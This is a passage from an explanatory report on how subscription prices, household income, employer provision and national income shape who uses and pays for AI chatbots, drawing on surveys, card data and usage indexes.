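How much a better model helps also depends on the kind of work. Anthropic has published scores for Opus 5.5, which the $20 plan includes, and Fable 5.2, which generally requires the $100 plan or extra payment. On the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a professional, Fable scored 41.3% and Opus 21.3%. On one demanding coding test, Fable scored 49.1% and Opus 45.5%. On a test of office work called AA-Briefcase, Fable did better when graders marked the work against a list of criteria, but Opus was slightly ahead in the ratings, with 1,800 points to 1,785.

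A freelancer who hands whole projects to an AI could therefore gain a lot from the more expensive plan, while someone who mostly writes reports might notice no difference. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, but it also recommends that customers start with Opus for most everyday coding and office work, which suggests it isn't trying to push everyone towards its most expensive product.

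### Who can afford which plan

There is no official standard for an affordable chatbot. The 2%-of-income target for broadband can serve as a rough benchmark. For a monthly subscription, the calculation is:

income per head needed = 12 × monthly price ÷ 0.02 = 600 × monthly price

A $20 plan meets the target where national income per head is at least $12,000 a year. A $200 plan meets it only where income is at least $120,000, a level that no large country reaches.

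The table applies this to three countries, using rounded World Bank figures for national income per head of about $85,000 in the United States, $2,700 in India and $1,000 to $2,000 in Nigeria. Nigeria's figure is a range because the naira lost much of its value in 2023 and 2024, so its income in dollars depends heavily on the measure and exchange rate used.

| Monthly price | Income per head at which it costs 2% | United States | India | Nigeria |
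|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $4,800 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 5–10% |
| $20 | $12,000 | 0.3% | 9% | 12–24% |
| $100 | $60,000 | 1.4% | 44% | 60–120% |
| $200 | $120,000 | 2.8% | 89% | 120–240% |

The $20 plan easily meets the target in the United States but misses it by a wide margin in India and Nigeria. It takes about 30 times as large a share of average income in India as in the United States. The $200 plan misses the target even in the United States, and in Nigeria it costs more than an average person's entire income.

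The figures for India and Nigeria may be too high for Go, the cheapest plan, because OpenAI adjusts its price in some markets. The 2% benchmark is also strict for AI. The United Nations chose it for a basic connection, which people need before they can use any online service, and few would argue that everyone needs a $200 chatbot plan. But a subscription comes on top of the cost of the phone and data, which may already use up the 2%.

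### What national averages hide

A country's average income may not match what anyone there earns. If nine people earn $1,000 a year and a tenth earns $18,000, their average income is $2,700, the same as India's, though India's incomes are not divided this way. A $20 plan costs 9% of that average, but it costs each of the nine 24% of their income and the tenth 1.3%, which is within the target. A software engineer in Bengaluru may be in the tenth person's position. An American who earns $15,000 a year would pay 1.6% of their income for the $20 plan and 16% for the $200 plan, so the engineer could find a subscription easier to afford, despite living in a much poorer country.

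Share of income is only a stand-in for purchasing power. Suppose two people each earn $30,000 a year. One owns a home and has $6,000 left after necessities, while the other pays high rent and has $600 left. A $20 monthly plan would cost the first person 4% of what is left and the second 40%.

Rent and food cost less in India than in the United States, so an income of $18,000 leaves more to spare in India. But a subscription priced in dollars is not cheaper where rent is lower, and for a poor household it can cost as much as several days' food.

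The family of five in the earlier example has about $45 a month left after necessities, so a $20 plan would take 44% of it. A 20 GB data plan would cost them about the same, and they would still need data to use the chatbot. Separate accounts for both parents and the eldest child would cost $60 a month, more than the family has left. Sharing one login would save money, but OpenAI forbids this for Pro accounts.

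How a person pays can matter almost as much as the amount. Among the payment methods it compares, Anthropic lists only credit cards for its individual plans, and many people in poorer countries do not have one. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan* lists Pro at $20 a month or $200 a year. Paying yearly saves $40, but only for customers who can spare $200 at once, so a poorer subscriber may pay more for the same service.

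### Is free AI good enough?

These prices matter much less if most people lose little by staying on a free plan. Kirby Plessas, who pays $40 a month for ChatGPT and Gemini together, told Michigan Public that free AI is good enough for most people. Only about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February 2026, which seems to support this. But people may also not pay because they can't afford to, because their employer already pays, or because they have never seen what the paid version can do.

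A better test is to compare the answers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported that OpenAI did this with financial, medical and legal questions when it updated its models in August. Compared with the previous model, answers containing a factual error were 62% less common with the free model, Luna, and 68% less common with the paid model, Sol. If the previous model had made errors in 100 of every 1,000 answers, Luna would make them in 38 and Sol in 32. Free users have a slightly higher risk of a wrong answer than paying users, but both have a much lower risk than before. OpenAI ran the test internally, and it covered only factual errors. A paid answer could still be more useful, for example by including a question about something the user forgot to mention or a better way to deal with a debt.

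For everyday use, the claim looks largely right. Someone who wants to understand a hospital letter, practise a language or draft a complaint can use a free chatbot as often as they like. Before August, many would have run out of messages halfway through. Pam Dean, who now subscribes to both ChatGPT and Claude, told Michigan Public about being "stuck in the middle of something" when she reached the free limit. OpenAI has since removed that reason to pay for ChatGPT, at least for text chats.

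The claim is weaker for long tasks, where small differences in reliability add up. If a job has 50 steps that must all be right, and errors at different steps are independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right finishes the job correctly about 61% of the time. A model that gets 98% right does so about 36% of the time. Hardly anyone would notice the difference between these two models on a single question. Real results may differ from this calculation because agents can catch some of their own mistakes, but checking takes more computation, which costs more.

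Free plans also restrict the tools for long tasks. Claude's free plan leaves out its coding agent, Research tool and task scheduling. Free ChatGPT users had only limited access to the agents Codex and Work in August, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). A shopkeeper on a free plan can get good advice on how to build a stock-control system, while one with a paid agent can ask it to build the system and may have a working version by the evening.

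Whether free AI is good enough for "most tasks" depends partly on how one counts them. Most messages to chatbots are probably questions that a free model handles well. But if each task is weighted by the time or money it saves, a few long jobs could outweigh hundreds of quick questions, and free plans offer the least for those long jobs. What people ask for also depends on the AI they have. Someone who has only ever used a free chatbot may never think of giving it a week's work, and a survey of that person's needs would show that the free plan meets them.

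The difference could grow if agents become the main way people use AI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Michigan Public that OpenAI will probably always offer a free version of the current product, but he would not promise one for its successor. Turley imagines a personal assistant that looks for ways to help while its owner is away from the screen. It would use computation all day, even when nobody has asked it anything, so offering it free to a billion people would cost far more than answering their questions does.

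## AI use and payment by household income

Website records, surveys and card payments partly show which AI households use and pay for, while prices show only which plans they could afford. Most of the detailed data by income come from the United States, where the cost of getting online keeps fewer people from using a chatbot than in poorer countries.

### ChatGPT on home computers

Comscore, a company that measures website audiences, offers households free software and similar rewards for installing a program that records the sites they visit. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) used these records to track browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. They weighted the panel to match Census figures for income and age because it contained too many households at the top and bottom of the income range.

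The table gives the share of each income group that had ever visited ChatGPT on a home computer. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| Income group | Late 2023 | Mid-2024 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.1% | 8.8% | 13.3% |
| Middle | 8.1% | 10.4% | 14.3% |
| High | 12.0% | 15.3% | 20.3% |
| Point gap, high minus low | 4.9 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Ratio gap, high divided by low | 1.69 | 1.74 | 1.53 |

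Blank and colleagues describe the divide as "widening". The gap between the high-income and low-income groups did grow over the year in percentage points, from 4.9 to 7.0. But the ratio of high-income to low-income use fell from 1.69 to 1.53, after a small rise in the first half, because the share of users grew by 87% in the low-income group and by 69% in the high-income group.

The widening percentage-point gap is weak evidence of a lasting divide. Both groups started at zero when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so the gap would have grown at first even if poorer households were only adopting it later. In late 2024 the low-income group was at 13.3%, a level the high-income group had passed early that year, so the low-income group was nine or ten months behind. The data end there, too early to show whether the delay grew or shrank.

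The age gap widened more clearly than the income gap. AI use rose from 14.1% to 24.1% among households with a young head and from 6.3% to 10.6% among those with an old one. The gap between them grew from 7.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and the ratio rose slightly, from 2.24 to 2.27. Both the gap and the ratio were larger by age than by income.

The study has no data from phones, so a family that used ChatGPT only on a phone counts as a non-user. Poorer Americans are more likely to depend on a phone for internet access, so the study probably misses more of their use and overstates the income gap. "Ever used" includes even households that tried ChatGPT only once. Low income can also be misleading, because the low-income group includes students and recent graduates who are heavy users.

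### How much ChatGPT helped at home

Blank and colleagues also tried to measure what households gained, starting with how useful ChatGPT was likely to be to each one. They used a language model to list five main activities for each of about 160,000 websites and to classify whether ChatGPT could do or assist with each activity. A household's "exposure" is the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five. Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet scored high on this measure, while Netflix and Facebook scored low.

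Exposure, the share of time online that households were already spending on things ChatGPT could help with, averaged 10.0% in the low-income group and 11.2% in the high-income group. Households with higher exposure were more likely to take up ChatGPT, but the relationship is weak. Applying the study's estimate to the two averages accounts for only about 0.2 points of the 7-point income gap, so a lack of suitable tasks at home is not a good explanation for poorer households' lower use.

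Comparing users with non-users would not show what ChatGPT does, because people often start using it when their lives change. Someone who loses a job may ask ChatGPT for help with cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, without the first causing the second. The study therefore uses exposure as an instrument, meaning something that makes people more likely to adopt ChatGPT but, if the method is sound, affects their later browsing in no other way. The calculation is then a division:

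effect of adopting ChatGPT = change in browsing per unit of exposure ÷ change in adoption per unit of exposure

A one-unit increase in log exposure was associated with increases of 0.029 in log time on leisure sites and 0.019 in the probability of having used ChatGPT. Dividing the first by the second gives an increase of about 1.5 in log time, which means that adopters spent roughly four and a half times as long on leisure sites as they otherwise would have. Their time on productive sites, such as those for education, shopping and job searches, did not change.

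Browsing records show how long a task took but not how much the household got done, so the study estimates efficiency with a model of how people divide their time online between leisure and chores. It uses changes in local rain and snow, which affect how long people spend online, to estimate part of the model. The study's preferred estimate is that chores must have become 76% to 176% more efficient to produce the observed shift towards leisure. A task that used to take an hour would then take between 22 and 34 minutes.

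These estimates are probably too high. Dividing by 0.019 multiplies the leisure result, and any error in it, by more than fifty. For example, some families may have used school websites heavily in 2021 because of the pandemic, then returned to entertainment sites by 2024. The study controls for the broad types of site each household visited, but even a small remaining effect of this shift would look like a large effect of ChatGPT. The leisure result is also barely statistically significant.

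It is also hard to believe that ChatGPT more than quadrupled the time its users spent on leisure sites when they used it so little. In late 2024, it accounted for 0.40% of all browsing time, and 16.3% of households had tried it, so it took up perhaps 2.5% of browsing time in those households. The study supports the view that ChatGPT saves households time, but the amount is very uncertain.

### Surveys that include phones

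The U.S. Census Bureau (2026) provides a newer and broader measure, based on a June 2025 survey of a sample of about 30,000 households and released in April 2026. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that AI use in the previous two months ranged from 40.2% in households with incomes under $25,000 to 76.7% in those with $150,000 or more, a gap of 36.5 points and a ratio of 1.9. The question covered AI on any device, so the lack of phone data in the Comscore study cannot fully explain the income gap there.

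However, the Census Bureau asked whether anyone in the household had used AI, and richer households tend to have more adults. If every adult had the same 40% chance of using AI, independently of the others, 40% of one-adult households and 64% of two-adult households would report use. Household size could therefore explain much of the difference between income groups. In a regression on 7,209 adults from the same survey, reported in the Phoenix Center's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists*, AI use rose strongly with both income and education and fell with age.

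Poorer Americans may be catching up in AI use. NORC's *AmeriSpeak AI Adoption Report Wave Two*, based on 2025 polls, found that adoption grew fastest among lower-income Americans. It also found that overall growth came from people going straight from no use to daily use, which makes it less likely that the new users were only trying AI out. The percentage-point gap between income groups may still have grown, as it did in the Comscore data.

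### Which chatbot people use

The income gap depends heavily on the chatbot. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and use, combined three surveys from March and April 2026, with about 5,000 respondents in total. It calculated the share of each chatbot's weekly users living in households with incomes of $100,000 or more. Among all American adults, that share is 50%.

Together with the share of all adults who use a service, this gives an estimate of weekly use in each half of the population:

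weekly use in a group = group's share of the service's users × weekly use among all adults ÷ group's share of adults

The higher-income half made up 60% of ChatGPT users. The full results of the first survey (Ipsos, 2026) show that 31% of all adults had used ChatGPT in the past week, so about 37% of the higher-income half had done so (0.60 × 31% ÷ 0.50). The table shows the same calculation for six services.

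| Service | Share of users at $100,000 or more | Weekly use, $100,000 or more | Weekly use, under $100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 80% | 5% | 1% | 4.0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 64% | 14% | 8% | 1.8 |
| ChatGPT | 60% | 37% | 25% | 1.5 |
| Grok | 56% | 6% | 4% | 1.3 |
| Google Gemini | 56% | 23% | 19% | 1.3 |
| Meta AI | 37% | 6% | 10% | 0.6 |

People in the higher-income half were about four times as likely to use Claude as those in the lower-income half, and a little over half as likely to use Meta AI. The Claude estimate is based on only 201 users, and its margin of error runs from 3 to 5.4 times as likely. Even the low end is well above the ratio for any other service in the table.

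Where people come across each product is a more likely explanation for this pattern than price alone, since Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all have free plans and their main paid plans cost about the same. Among Meta AI's users, 55% had used it inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger, which people of all incomes already have. Among Copilot's users, 61% had used it inside a Microsoft product such as Word or Excel, which many people use in office jobs. Claude is popular for programming, and programmers are well paid.

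Still, what people get depends on the service they use. Someone who uses AI only through a button in a messaging app may never see the models and agents that a heavy Claude user works with. The definition of Gemini use is also broad, since 47% of people who reported using it had seen an AI-generated answer at the top of a Google search.

### Who pays for a subscription

Far fewer households pay for AI than use it. Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) found that about 3% of the bank's customer households paid for AI services in 2026. About 60% of the payers spent $20 a month or less, and 7% spent more than $100, which works out to about one in 500 of the bank's customer households.

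Households earning over $125,000 were the most likely to pay for AI. But spending by the typical paying household grew fastest in the $75,000–$125,000 group, at more than twice the rate of the group above it. This growth reflects middle-income subscribers spending more, for example by moving to a better plan, and doesn't measure how many middle-income households started to subscribe.

Two other sources track the share of people paying for AI over time. Consumer Edge, which analyses card transactions, reports that in the first quarter of 2026 about 5% of cardholders in the income group above $150,000 paid for AI, compared with 2.4% to 3.7% in each of the lower groups. The gap between the highest and lowest groups had grown from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points in a year. PNC's *Consumer Health Check* (2026) divides the American bank's customers into three equal groups by income. From January 2025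 to January 2026, the share of households with an AI subscription rose from 0.2% to 0.6% in the lower third, from 0.5% to 1.3% in the middle third and from 1.2% to 3.0% in the higher third.

Consumer Edge does not give the ratio between the highest-income and lowest-income groups, but its other figures imply it. The highest-income group rose by 2.5 points to 5% in 2026, so it was at 2.5% in 2025. The lowest-income group was 1.4 points lower that year, at 1.1%. The ratio was therefore about 2.3 in 2025 and 2.1 in 2026.

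PNC's rounded percentages give a ratio of the higher income third to the lower third of 6 in 2025 and 5 in 2026, but the 2025 ratio is unreliable because it uses a figure rounded to 0.2%. PNC's growth rates are more precise, at 173% for the lower third and 153% for the higher third. Using them to work back from the 2026 ratio of 5.0 gives about 5.4 for 2025.

| Data | Period | Highest group | Lowest group | Point gap | Ratio gap |
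|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Edge | Early 2025 | 2.5% | 1.1% | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Consumer Edge | Early 2026 | 5.0% | 2.4% | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| PNC | January 2025 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 | about 5.4 |
| PNC | January 2026 | 3.0% | 0.6% | 2.4 | about 5.0 |

As with ChatGPT use on home computers, the gap in payment therefore grew in percentage points while the ratio fell. The falls in the ratio are small, and Consumer Edge's may only reflect rounding. Both companies describe the gap as widening, by which they mean the gap in percentage points.

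The ratios for payment are also larger than the ratio of 1.5 for ChatGPT use, as one would expect if income matters more once AI costs money. But the comparison is rough, because each source divides people by income differently.

### Why the payment figures disagree

PNC's ratio is more than twice Consumer Edge's, possibly in part because PNC estimates income by adding up the money that flows into a customer's PNC accounts over twelve months. A well-paid customer whose salary goes to another bank can be placed in the lower third, and if that customer also pays for ChatGPT with the other bank's card, PNC's data won't include the subscription. Such customers would make the lower third look less likely to pay than it is.

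Consumer Edge's rates by age and by income are hard to reconcile if both describe the same people at the same time. The highest rate for any age group is nearly 3%, but the rates by income range from 2.4% to 5%. The trend over the year is therefore safer to use than the exact levels.

All card data miss some AI payments. A subscription bought inside a phone app may appear as a payment to Apple or Google, and AI included in a larger software package may not be identifiable as AI. A bank's data cover only its own customers, and Bank of America includes only cardholders who make at least five transactions a month. That leaves out people who pay mostly in cash, who tend to be poorer.

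Surveys find many more subscribers. In Parks Associates' *AI Is Moving Beyond Free*, 22% of consumers in American households with internet access reported using a paid version of a generative AI tool in the second quarter of 2026, up from 15% in late 2024. Some of them get access through an employer. In Ipsos's March survey, 4% of adults reported paying for ChatGPT themselves, 5% for Copilot and 3% for Gemini, though some people may be counted more than once across these figures.

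Surveys have the opposite weakness, because people misreport what they have. The March survey asked about a made-up service called Clarity AI, and 1% of adults said their employer or school paid for their subscription to it. A quarter of people with paid access to ChatGPT said they had Pro, its most expensive plan, but few of the Bank of America customers who pay for AI spend over $100. Many people may call any paid plan "pro". The share of Americans who pay for AI themselves is probably above the 2–3% in bank data and well below 22%.

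### Could more people afford to pay?

Most American households could find $20 a month for AI if they wanted it enough, so those that pay for streaming but not for AI have made a choice about what is worth the money. In CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, PNC economist Brian LeBlanc says about 25% of consumers pay for monthly streaming subscriptions and 5% of households spend money on sports betting apps. PNC's figure for AI was about 2%.

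Many users have little reason to upgrade. In the March survey, 62% of weekly AI users had done only one or two quick tasks on the day they used it most. Just over half had never had to wait before sending another message, and only 14% had to wait at least once a week. The share who run into limits has probably fallen since OpenAI dropped its limit on free text chats in August.

But the poorest households are less able to afford this choice. According to PNC, inflation-adjusted spending was about 4% below its 2019 level among its lower-income customers and 15% above it among its higher-income customers. Bank of America cites tight budgets as one reason fewer low-income households pay for AI. It adds that people in well-paid industries such as finance may encounter AI at work and then want it at home. Card data cannot separate these two explanations.

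### AI that employers pay for

Many people have an AI subscription that their employer pays for, so they never have to decide whether it is worth $20. This access depends more on a person's job than on how much money they have, but better-paid jobs are more likely to involve AI.

In a November 2025 survey by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 15.9% of workers earning under $50,000 had used AI in their job in the past year, compared with 66.3% of those earning over $200,000 (*Use of Gen AI in the Workplace*, Liberty Street Economics, 2026). The ratio is 4.2, more than twice the 1.9 in the Census figures for households. The income groups differ between the two sources, but the contrast suggests that AI use varies more with income at work than at home.

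Of all the workers surveyed, 37% said their workplace offered no AI tools, and another 11% said it banned them. Only 16% had an employer that offered training. In Google's AI Works for America poll, conducted by Ipsos, only 27% of workers said their organisation provided AI tools. Workers who had both tools and guidance were 2.5 times as likely to use AI. Employers probably provide tools where they expect workers to use them, so giving everyone the same tools would have a smaller effect than that figure suggests.

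The March survey asked people who used AI for work how it was paid for. A third used only a service that their employer paid for or provided, half used only their own subscription or no subscription, and 11% used both kinds. In total, 44% used at least some AI that their employer paid for or provided. Employers and schools provided Copilot subscriptions twice as often as users paid for their own.

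People with employer-paid AI also use it more for their jobs. In Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*, 38% of employed people on free plans used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The share was 58% among those who paid for a plan themselves and 76% among those whose employer paid. Epoch AI notes that an employer's subscription may lead people to use AI at work, or employers may buy subscriptions for people who already do.

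Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (June 2026) found that 59% of workers used AI at work rarely or never. Among those who used it at work at least a few times a month, 51% did so only or mostly by choice, while 14% did so only or mostly because their employer required it.

### How employer-paid AI follows pay

An employer has more reason to buy AI for a worker whose time is expensive. The time that a subscription must save to pay for itself is:

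hours saved a month = monthly price ÷ cost of one hour of the worker's time

The $25 Claude team seat pays for itself if it saves 15 minutes a month for a lawyer whose time costs the firm $100 an hour, or 75 minutes for a clerk whose time costs $20 an hour. The $125 seat, which includes Anthropic's best public model, must save the lawyer 75 minutes a month and the clerk 6 hours and 15 minutes.

The cheaper seat would be worth buying for most workers who have a real use for AI. About a third of workers who had used AI in the past week told the Census Bureau that it let them finish tasks one to two hours faster (Stepler 2026, *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*). If the clerk saved that much time every week, it would easily be worth the price of the $25 seat, but it might not be worth the price of the $125 seat. So the price of a basic seat poorly explains why so many low-paid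 workers have no AI at work. Many of them clean, cook, drive or care for people, and a chatbot can do little of that work. Price could matter more for who gets the best models.

Google's ATLAS report, quoted in Wolf Street's *AI May Not Cause Total Jobs Armageddon Afterall* (2026), matched Gemini conversations to occupations. An occupation with 1% higher median pay had more than 2.5% higher AI use, even after allowing for education. The figure compares occupations, so it doesn't show whether a worker who got a raise would use AI more. Gemini has a free plan, so the kind of work people do is a more likely cause than the price. Google also found relatively high use for tasks that need low or middling expertise, so well-paid people may be handing over the easier parts of their jobs.

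To find out who has employer-paid AI, Epoch AI surveyed 1,103 employed Americans in July 2026. It asked the 469 who had used AI for work in the past week whether their main subscription for work was free, personal, employer-provided, or both personal and employer-provided, and sorted them into five occupational groups. The smallest group had only 49 people, so a result of 50% in that group would have a margin of error of at least 11 points either way. The survey can therefore detect large differences between occupations but not small ones. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a monthly survey that began in October, uses a different version of the question, so the two sets of answers are not directly comparable.

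Card data also misses AI plans that employers pay for, which can hide part of the income gap in paid access. In a hypothetical group of 100 well-paid and 100 low-paid workers, 40 of the well-paid workers get AI from their employer and another 5 pay for their own. Among the low-paid workers, 5 get it from their employer and another 2 pay. Card data would show 5 payers against 2, a ratio of 2.5, while the number of workers with a paid plan is 45 against 7, a ratio of 6.4. Card data will understate the gap whenever employers provide AI more unequally than people buy it.

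An employer's subscription is less useful than a personal one in some ways. Workers may not be allowed to use it for private matters, or may not want their employer to be able to see their health questions. They also lose it when they leave the job. A laid-off worker can lose a paid agent in the same week as a salary, when help with job applications and retraining would be most useful and a $20 subscription is hardest to justify.

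## AI use in rich and poor countries

Average incomes differ far more between countries than between American states, and AI use varies widely too. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures in its Economic Index, a series of reports on where people use Claude and what they use it for.

### How the Anthropic AI Usage Index works

Total use depends heavily on how many people a country has. India accounted for 5.8% of use of Claude.ai, the consumer version of Claude, in November 2025, second only to the United States, according to Anthropic. The Anthropic AI Usage Index corrects for population:

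Anthropic AI Usage Index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of working-age population

Anthropic scores each country by dividing its share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means use in proportion to population. In data from August 2025, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The average working-age person in Singapore therefore used Claude about 23 times as much as the average working-age person in Nigeria. Denmark scored 2.1 in November 2025.

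For the November figures, Anthropic (2026) randomly sampled a million conversations from free and paid accounts during one week and located them by IP address. It counted conversations, not people, so a country can score high because many people use Claude or because a few use it heavily. The index is also relative, so a country's score can fall while its people use Claude more, if use grows faster elsewhere. China is missing because Anthropic does not offer Claude there.

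### Ten times the income, five times the use

Across countries, 1% higher GDP per head goes with about 0.7% higher Claude use per head. Anthropic found the same income elasticity in August and November 2025. For larger differences in income, the percentages compound:

ratio of use = (ratio of income)^0.7

The formula predicts that a country with twice the income per head of another will have 1.6 times the use. At ten times the income it predicts five times the use, and at thirty times, about eleven. Use therefore rises more slowly than income, so a country with a tenth of another's income per head would have a fifth of its use, or twice as much Claude use per dollar of income. This is roughly what one would expect for a product with a free plan.

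The real difference may be larger, because Anthropic included only countries with at least 200 conversations in its sample. The countries that fall short are likely to be small, poor or both. Leaving out poor countries where people hardly use Claude makes use in poor countries look higher than it is.

The elasticity also doesn't show that higher income causes more AI use. Richer countries have more reliable internet connections, more years of schooling and more office jobs, and Anthropic says it does not know whether income drives adoption or is a proxy for something else.

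### Why some American states use more

Income at first appeared to matter even more between US states than between countries. In the August 2025 data, Anthropic found that states with 1% higher GDP per head had 1.8% higher use. A state 10% richer than another would therefore have about 19% more use, while a country 10% richer than another would have about 7% more.

However, income explained less of the variation among states than among countries. Use rises steeply with income on average, but individual states can lie far from the trend line. The District of Columbia scored 3.82 and Utah 3.78, although the District's GDP per head is several times Utah's. The District probably also makes the line steeper than it should be, because many people who work there live in Maryland or Virginia. Their output and office conversations with Claude count towards the District's totals, but they are not counted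 in its population.

The mix of jobs in a state fits the pattern better. In the November data, a 1% higher share of computer and mathematical workers in a state's workforce went with 0.36% higher use per head. By this estimate, a state with double the share of these workers would have 28% higher use. This factor accounted for nearly two thirds of the variation among states, as one would expect in a country where most people can afford a phone and data, and a Claude subscription costs the same everywhere. But programmers are also well paid, so the finding does not fully separate jobs from income.

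### States are converging and countries are not

Between August and November 2025, Claude use became more even across American states. Anthropic estimated that if the trend continued, use per head would be roughly equal in two to five years. The estimate assumes that every state's index moves towards 1 at the same rate:

index three months later = (index now)^β

If β is 1, nothing changes, and a smaller β means faster convergence. Anthropic's simplest estimate of β was 0.77, which would bring a state with an index of 2 down to about 1.7 in three months and 1.3 in a year. Sampling error may make convergence look faster than it is, because a state that scored too high by chance in August would probably score lower in November even if its residents had not changed their habits. When Anthropic corrected for this, using each state's mix of jobs, it got a β of 0.89, which would bring the same state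 down to only about 1.5 in a year.

With three more months of data, Anthropic (2026) reported in March that states were still converging in February, but more slowly, and raised its estimate to five to nine years. The forecast is unreliable because it roughly doubled after one more observation, though states were converging both times.

Inequality in use across countries hardly changed between August and November 2025, then rose slightly. By February 2026, the 20 countries with the highest use per head accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%. This calculation adds up each country's use per head, so Singapore counts as much as India, and a few small, rich countries can shift the result even if little changes for most of the world's people.

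The time of year may also have contributed. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude conversations between November and February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Since coursework makes up a larger share of use in poorer countries, data from a week in February could make their use look unusually low. The main text of the next edition, in June, has no new estimate of convergence.

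### Does income matter among middle-income countries?

Anthropic described uneven use around the world as "well-explained by GDP per capita". Strauss (2026) used Anthropic's own data to dispute this in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* Strauss divided 114 countries into three equal groups by income and estimated the elasticity of use with respect to income separately for each group. The last column of the table uses these elasticities to show how much extra use is associated with twice the income.

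| Countries | Income elasticity | Extra use at twice the income |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 0.76 | 69% |
| Middle-income | 0.44 | 36% |
| High-income | 0.63 | 55% |
| All 114 | 0.69 | 61% |

The middle group ranges from South Africa, with GDP of $9,273 per person of working age, to Poland, with $38,209. The elasticity for all countries predicts that Poles would use Claude about 2.7 times as much per head as South Africans, while the elasticity for the middle group predicts 1.9 times. Strauss concludes that countries such as Brazil and Thailand could raise AI use before they become richer, through education, infrastructure and knowledge of English.

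In an accompanying essay, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), Strauss writes that the relationship "largely evaporates" in the middle group. That is too strong for an elasticity of 0.44. Strauss also reports that income explains about 17% of the variation among middle-income countries once the Seychelles is left out. The Seychelles had a Claude index many times higher than that of any similar country, and Strauss suspects that much of its traffic came from people elsewhere who were hiding their location. Strauss says Anthropic should have excluded the country, but Anthropic states in its report that it did, because much of the traffic from the Seychelles that week was abusive.

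Even 17% is weaker evidence against Anthropic's claim than it seems. Countries in the same income group have similar incomes, so income can't explain much of the difference in AI use between them. Suppose income explains 70% of the variation in use across all countries, and the countries are spread evenly along the income scale. If the scale is cut into thirds, each group has only a ninth of the total variation in income. If income and use are related in the same way everywhere, income will then explain only about 21% of the variation in use within each group. Similarly, height predicts weight well among people of all ages but less well among adults of nearly the same height.

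The lower elasticity is better evidence for Strauss's view, because grouping countries by income does not by itself flatten the slope. It does make the slope harder to measure, since each group has only 38 countries. Strauss also used partial pooling, which estimates a slope for each group but pulls the slopes together where the data are too weak to distinguish them reliably. This gave a range of 0.33 to 0.74 for the elasticity, compared with Anthropic's 0.61 to 0.77. The wider range includes both 0.44 and 0.7. The essay describes the pull as very strong, which suggests that the data are little firm evidence of a difference between the groups.

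Strauss also argues that middle-income countries are "adopting beyond what wealth predicts", but a flatter slope cannot show this. It shows that richer and poorer countries within the group differ less than expected, and the group as a whole could still use Claude more or less than expected. These countries were not catching up either. According to the essay's figures, use in the typical middle-income country grew by 14% between August and November 2025, compared with 22% in the typical low-income country and 26% in the typical high-income one.

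The evidence still supports a large difference in use between the richest and poorest countries and a strong link between use and income among the poorest, but not the claim that income explains use equally well everywhere. Israel uses Claude about three times as much as its income predicts, while the Gulf states use it less than theirs predicts. Strauss is also right that Claude use is a poor guide to future living standards. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, told the *Financial Times* that living standards could diverge if productivity gains appear where adoption came early, but the index does not measure countries' productivity.

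### What share of people use any AI

Claude is not the most popular chatbot, so a low Claude index may be a poor measure of AI use in a country where most people use ChatGPT. Microsoft's AI diffusion reports instead estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during a given period. Microsoft starts from data on the use of its own products and adjusts for differences in devices and internet access. The adjustments are likely to matter most in countries where people mainly use phones, so the estimates for poor countries are probably the least certain. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* describes the measure as imperfect but the best available for comparing countries.

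The reports divide the world into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South. The first row of the table comes from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and the second from Microsoft's next report (2026). The third comes from a Chinese news report on the September edition, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gaps are calculated from the shares.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Point gap | Ratio gap |
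|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, which is true in percentage points. From the second half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, use rose by 4.1 points in the North and 2.1 in the South. But the South started lower, so its use grew almost as fast in proportion, by 15% compared with the North's 17%. In the latest quarter, the South's use grew slightly faster proportionally than the North's. The ratio between the two has barely changed.

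Income does not explain the ranking of rich countries well. The United States had an AI use rate of 33.0% in the second quarter of 2026, which put it 21st, while Norway, Ireland and France were close to 50%. Americans are on average much richer than the French, so being unable to afford AI doesn't explain their lower use. Singapore had 64.3%. The United Arab Emirates came first with 73.3%, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). IT之家 gives 70.1%, probably in error, since that was the Emirates' figure for the previous quarter.

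The Emirates also show that one company's data can be misleading. Strauss's analysis finds that the Gulf states use Claude less than their income would predict. But the Emirates, one of those states, lead the world in overall AI use.

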